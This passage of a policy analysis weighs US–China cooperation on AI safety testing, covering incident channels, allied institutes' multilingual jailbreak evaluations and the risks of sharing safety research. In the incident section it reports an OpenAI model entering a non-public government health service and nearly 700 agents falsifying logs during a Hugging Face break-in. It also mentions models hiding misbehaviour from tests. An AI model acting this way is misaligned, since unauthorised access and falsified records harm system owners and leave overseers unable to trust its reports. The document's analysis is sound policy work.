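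American competition regulators have signalled scepticism about an exemption, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, gives one reason for scepticism. He argues that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. President Trump has also rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China get ahead. Even a friendly administration could offer only limited protection, because a promise not to prosecute would not stop customers or competitors from suing. The companies would need an act of Congress for lasting protection.

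A narrower proposal, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, has advanced further and has reportedly become part of a defence bill. It would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage without breaking competition law. In September, Kitson considered it unlikely that Congress would regulate AI before the end of the year. The exemption would help Anthropic warn OpenAI about a hacking group. As described, it would not obviously cover a finding that models hide their intentions, and it would not permit a joint slowdown. Because it treats China as a source of threats, it would also do little for a company that wanted to compare alignment results with Alibaba.

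## Government talks and safety institutes

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI risks since 2024, and their presidents met three times in 2026. These talks matter for alignment research if specialists exchange test methods and findings, but so far diplomats have nearly always just exchanged positions. Government scientists from allied countries, by contrast, have run tests together.

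### A science agreement without AI

The oldest official channel between the United States and China dates from January 1979, when Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and the two governments renewed it for five years that December. The agreement sets terms for joint work between government agencies, for example on influenza or earthquakes, but university researchers in the two countries don't need it to write papers together.

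The renewed agreement is narrower than the old one. The State Department said it covers only basic research and does not support the development of "critical and emerging technologies". The renewal also added rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data. The White House's list of these technologies includes AI and, since February 2024, technologies for improving AI safety. An American agency would therefore struggle to use the agreement for a joint alignment project. By contrast, the scientists at the Venice dialogue had asked governments three months before the renewal to keep safety separate from their competition over AI.

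### Geneva, Lima and Seoul

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Carnegie Endowment researcher Scott Singer (2026) writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress.

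The Chinese delegation had some reason to raise export controls, since access to chips affects which Chinese laboratories can train and study large models. But an American testing expert could not compare methods with a diplomat who had never run a test. Singer thinks the United States was right to reject a deal that traded chips for safety promises, and should do so again.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was important but had no technical content. Each country could keep it without learning anything about the other's systems, and neither explained how outsiders could verify compliance.

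The Chinese company Zhipu AI had made more detailed promises in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would test for them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their plans before the Paris summit of February 2025.

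Rivals could have compared their methods without meeting if every signatory had published its safety policy. By late 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. Zhipu could read how Anthropic or OpenAI set their thresholds, but they had no comparable document from Zhipu. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List over alleged help to China's military. The listing does not stop Zhipu from publishing a safety plan, but other Chinese companies could see that signing in Seoul had not protected Zhipu.

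### From Beijing to the trade talks

AI was on the agenda again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and both governments had reason to expect Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Just before the visit, Singer proposed that the two sides start with methods for testing models for extreme risks.

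For example, they could discuss how to organise a red team, which deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. He argued that they should not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data. He also wanted AI companies to advise the American negotiators, who might otherwise give away trade secrets by accident.

It isn't clear how much of this the presidents discussed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the May and September summits, along with a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs.

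US and Chinese economic officials then took over the subject. On 20 September they discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round of trade talks. It was the first only under the trade mechanism, because the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

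Including AI in the trade talks means that senior officials discuss it on a regular schedule. But it shares the agenda with tariffs and investment, and neither chairman runs a body that tests models. The Treasury does have some responsibility for frontier AI at home, because an executive order of June 2026 put it and two security agencies in charge of a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to new models. CAISI, the American testing body, has agreements to test models from five companies before release. However, its parent agency is only consulted on the new scheme, and Brookings found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing at all.

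### What counts as an incident

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI in general. Alignment researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the name makes the talks sound more specialised than the governments announced. The governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on timing. The United States promised another exchange "by November", and China promised one "in November".

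The incident channel could be more useful to safety researchers than another general discussion, because a warning would have to include some facts about what a system did. But the governments did not say which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents, each would need to make its large AI companies report them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes.

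Suggestions for the threshold vary. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The difference matters for accidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

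Intent is also hard to establish from outside. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. A Chinese company that found such an intrusion on its servers might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that neither government had a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion like this was not an attack.

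A short warning might be enough to prevent retaliation, but to fix the underlying alignment problem, researchers would need to know what the model was trying to do and how it got past its safeguards. That information could also expose a company's secrets or help an attacker, and Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect it.

As of 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government is known to have named anyone since. For now, the channel is better described as an agreement to build a hotline than as a working hotline.

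### Bessent's plan for Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This was the most technical aim either government had announced. Bessent also wanted the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects, so they may have been on only the American agenda.

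Such an exchange could cover how to design a test, who should run it and how to tell whether a model detects that it is being tested, but it would not necessarily commit either country to act on the results. In a Caixin essay, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Two governments could use the same tests and still disagree about which results should stop a release.

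Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would make "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would contain or when negotiations would start.

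Bessent was more specific on television that day, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope was uncertain because he referred once to "any military decisions" and once only to a "major military operation", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first phrase could cover an automatic defence against an incoming missile, but the second might not.

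It is also unclear what human involvement means. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or must confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person could then be involved in every decision without exercising much judgement.

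The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The White House put the nuclear promise in writing. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but China has not publicly confirmed it.

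### Did the November round take place?

United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. No other outlet is known to have given that date, and by 5 December no public report had confirmed that the round took place, who attended or what they discussed.

The governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) does place the new dialogue in Shenzhen in its summary of Bessent's speech. But five days after the summit, a photo caption with Abiri's essay still described the next dialogue as due in November. The caption is only slight evidence that the dialogue hadn't happened yet, because an editor could have reused an old one. The officials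 could also have met privately or postponed the meeting. Neither side has published a test method or result from the dialogue.

Competition continued alongside the talks. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, had suggested the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

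### How allied institutes test together

In November 2024, safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to start an international network. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became CAISI that June. In December 2025 the group both belong to became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name presumably made membership easier for the Trump administration to accept, since it had already removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

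One of the network's joint exercises tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore led it, and every member except the United States took part. The participants prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used these to test two open-weight models in five areas: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both an AI model and people reviewed the answers, with the AI model grading them.

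The results, published in June 2025, showed that safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied. A low score in Telugu, for example, could mean that the model had given a dangerous answer or that the grader had misjudged a safe one. A laboratory without people who read Telugu might not be able to tell which had happened.

The institutes also learned that the test needed translations that made sense in the local culture, more thorough checks of the instructions given to the AI grader, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers. A word-for-word translation of an American tax fraud question, for instance, might describe a scheme that nobody in Nairobi would attempt. The partners gained this kind of practical knowledge, which Bessent proposed to exchange with China, by doing the work together.

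The exercise mostly concerned misuse and privacy, so it is not evidence about whether models deceive people or resist correction. It required little trust because participants could download both models. Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages, and Chinese scientists could have taken part on the same terms, but China is not a member of the network.

### China's counterpart

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the institutes, does no testing, so joint testing would depend on a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer reports that the laboratory's tests for extreme risks produced results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered similar to his company's. The two sides may therefore have enough in common to compare methods in detail.

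CnAISDA's known foreign contacts have mostly taken place at conferences, starting with its launch alongside the Paris summit. Researchers from Tsinghua, its main base, later worked on the Singapore Consensus with staff from several foreign institutes, but only as individuals. CnAISDA is not publicly known to have run a joint test with a foreign institute.

American government testers have instead examined Chinese models on their own. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from this result, but the Commerce Department presented it as a warning against relying on Chinese AI. A joint test would have let the engineers question the method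 before publication, as OpenAI and Anthropic could when they tested each other's models.

China is also building its own international arrangements. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that belongs to CnAISDA, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Brookings describes this as part of an effort to build an alternative structure for governing AI. If Chinese-led testing develops separately from the allied institutes' work, each group could produce safety scores that the other can't easily interpret.

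## Why some safety topics are shared more readily than others

Scientists from rival countries have written research priorities together, but no public record shows American and Chinese government testers examining a model together. One possible reason is that some safety topics are more dangerous to share than others. In their paper on cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues examine this by rating four areas of research against four risks.

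### What can go wrong

The first two risks come from capability spillover, which happens when safety work also makes AI systems more powerful. Joint research might advance everyone's AI capabilities, including dangerous ones. It might also help the rival in particular, for example by giving it expertise or computers it lacked.

The third risk is that partners reveal other national secrets. For example, researchers may need to know a lot about their own country's networks to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. The fourth is that a partner uses the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

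Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of spillover because it makes a model both less likely to do harm and better at doing what its owner wants. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that a rival could use such a technique to build more useful systems of every kind, including offensive ones. Spillover can also be hard to predict. They note that safety-motivated research into how models work internally seems to have helped engineers build models that handle longer texts.

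Some safety methods make models less capable. Machine unlearning, for example, suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that unlearning currently makes models safer but also prevents some legitimate uses of that knowledge. A rival would gain little power from a better unlearning method.

Alignment research as a whole may be harder to separate from capability research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow AI development, because nobody can use an uncontrollable system effectively for automated research. If so, the most successful alignment research could also do the most to speed up AI development.

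### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues rate each area as follows.

| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
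| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification mechanisms** check claims that somebody has already made, such as that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset or used a certain amount of computing power. Confirming such a claim does not improve the model. The partners can also decide in advance what a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

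An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a flaw into the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws. The tools were also immature in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that year that existing methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification were inadequate for language models.

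**Shared protocols** are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. They rank as the safest area because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political. Chinese organisations have sometimes used the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to push standards that suit them, and then applied those standards to foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider this an exception in a system that generally works.

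**Infrastructure** means the software and computers that researchers use for safety work. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model, although the others would be more likely to notice than if it used its own machines. General testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, is less sensitive because it reveals little about any country's systems.

**Evaluations** only measure a model, but finding the limit of its abilities requires techniques for drawing them out. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into their products. Tests for weapons knowledge can also expose specialist secrets, while tests for false or biased answers mostly don't.

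The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and they cover only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area for later research, so a topic could be rated low-risk because it hardly matters. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues with Chinese scientists. All the authors gave affiliations outside China, and a Chinese team might well have worried about revealing different information.

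### Safer by 25 percent, more capable by 2

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a test for borderline cases. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

Sheehan doesn't define these percentages, but a rough model shows what the argument depends on. Let A be the harm that Americans can expect from accidents with Chinese models and from criminals misusing them. Let S be the harm they can expect from the Chinese state's deliberate use of the same models. Suppose the technique cuts the first kind of harm by a quarter, and that both kinds grow in proportion to capability. After Chinese developers adopt it,

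expected harm = 0.75 × 1.02 × A + 1.02 × S

This is a change of −0.235A + 0.02S, so sharing the technique makes Americans safer unless S is more than about 12 times A. Someone who worries about escaped agents and terrorists will want to share it, but others who agree on what the technique does may not want to if they see the Chinese state as by far the greater danger.

The result also depends on how people respond. If developers trusted the safer model enough to use it a third more, the reduction in accidents would disappear. A rival might also find a way to take the 2 percent capability gain and leave out the rest. And a small gain in capability might cause a large increase in harm if it is just enough for a model to complete a cyberattack that it used to fail.

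The 25 percent improvement would also be hard to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because models may hide their misbehaviour. A technique that only taught models to behave well during tests could look like a 25 percent improvement while giving the rival a slightly more capable model that was no safer.

Sheehan's argument fails for tests of biological weapons knowledge. A detailed test contains expert questions and correct answers, and perhaps the prompts that get a model to cooperate. Sharing it makes no model safer until a developer acts on the results. In the meantime, someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the scores to track their progress. The knowledge could also reach people outside both governments, and the threat from such people is the main reason for running the tests. Sheehan accepts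 that there can be "a fine line" between testing for a capability and building it, and would discuss general approaches instead where the details are too risky.

One way to decide what to share is Scott Singer's proposal to compare testing methods but keep specialist knowledge and prompts secret. In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), he and Christina Knight give the example of a laboratory measuring whether AI helps people with different levels of training make a substance faster than they could with published literature. The two sides could compare security rules and choose harmless substances to stand in for dangerous ones. For safeguards, Knight and Singer would likewise have the two sides discuss filters and usage limits that work outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

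The most sensitive subjects are also among those that experts most want governments to discuss. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports asking 13 experts to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chance of progress in official talks. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats had some of the highest combined scores. The sample was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result suggests that sensitive topics are often important, so choosing only the safest topics would leave out some of the most valuable ones.

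### Joint research, parallel work or pressure

Supporters of broad joint research argue that the dangers cross borders and that neither country has all the expertise. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have asked for technical workshops and visiting researchers as well as agreed limits. Xiao proposes a permanent technical working group that would compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways to classify risks. Part of the reasoning is that a government that mistakes an AI malfunction for an attack may have little time to discover the error before it retaliates, so its experts need to know their counterparts beforehand.

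This view also has support in Washington. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that the two countries could do joint research and red-team testing without having similar laws.

Xiao considers the obstacles more political than technical, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. This view of the obstacles is convincing for emergency contacts, which reveal little, but less so for detailed tests of weapons knowledge, which would stay sensitive even if relations improved.

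Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. They would share some information about emerging threats and how to detect them, but neither side's safety work would depend on the other's promises. He doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other, but in a long technical conversation an American tester can judge whether a Chinese counterpart has thought seriously about a risk. That is useful to know, even if it doesn't prove that China will act.

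Sheehan would also walk away from talks that offered chips in exchange for safety, because a government that tested models only to get export controls lifted would probably do it half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support the parallel approach and include alignment methods among the topics to discuss. They add that the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. The parallel approach would not require either country to slow down, and Sheehan admits that it may not be enough if the dangers grow quickly.

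Opponents argue that an exchange mostly helps the rival. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor's *Debatable* that an official AI channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get technology and catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He also thinks any agreement on AI safety would be impossible to verify, and he expects China to break it.

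McGuire would still accept a dialogue limited to safety if the United States also tightened export controls until its lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously. This is nearly the opposite of Xiao's request for restraint before talks. This strategy could also backfire. Kimmel observes that China has responded to its weaker nuclear position by building more weapons instead of negotiating limits, and it might do the same with AI.

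Another objection is that talks give a government credit it hasn't earned. Kimmel, who favours cooperation, describes the concern that either side might use a dialogue to look responsible while delaying real limits. Guest and Williams mention a related complaint from American policymakers, that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. These are good reasons to be careful with summits and joint declarations, but they apply much less to a paper on deceptive models, which brings neither government much prestige.

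Chinese officials also fear that the exchange mainly benefits the other side. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise. Either side's fear is enough to prevent the exchange.

Several sceptics point to the difficulty of verification, an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for joint work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of possible Chinese promises to slow down that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* notes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which arms treaties limited between the world wars. Both are good arguments against signing a binding agreement now, but they also support research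 into what an AI treaty could measure.

### Low risk or already public?

If low risk were enough to make rivals share, they should have shared work on verification and protocols the most. This is partly true of protocols, since American and Chinese researchers have agreed on research priorities and on principles for managing AI agents. Standards can also spread without anyone sharing a secret, as happened in biology. Knight and Singer recount that China rewrote its rules on gene editing after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. On paper, many of the rules now match those in Europe and North America.

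Low risk does not fully explain which topics are shared. A common definition of an AI incident is low-risk, but the American and Chinese governments have announced a channel for incidents without publicly defining the term. Verification fits this explanation even less well. The IDAIS scientists called for research on it in Venice in 2024, but no joint American–Chinese project is publicly known. Developers have little use for verification tools until there is an agreement to verify, and governments are reluctant to make an agreement until they have the tools.

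Chinese and American researchers have shared, in both directions, a safety method that clearly also improves performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite Peking University's Safe RLHF paper as an example of such research, and American researchers were able to build on it because the team had published its method, data and code. Open-weight models transfer far more capability than any single safety method, and researchers in both countries use them every day.

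This suggests that sharing has followed what is already public more closely than what is low-risk. It doesn't refute the framework, which is advice about deliberate cooperation, not a forecast of what people will download. Shared concern about a risk is also a poor predictor of what gets shared. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, including strong overlap on the need for transparency. Although the documents date from 2024 or earlier, this broad agreement has led to few joint projects.

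Risk still influences what becomes public. OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on human feedback in 2017, when governments paid much less attention to AI as a strategic technology. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Using the model to fix Chinese software could have protected people elsewhere, but the model could also have helped someone attack that software.

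Some alignment research should be fairly safe to publish even now. Guest and Williams list methods that stop a model from seeking power or that detect unusual behaviour, and tests for whether a misaligned model could evade oversight. Whether foreign researchers can use such work depends largely on what developers release. According to Thorbecke, Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Foreign researchers can't compare methods with the other five from their published work, even if the tests may be harmless to share.
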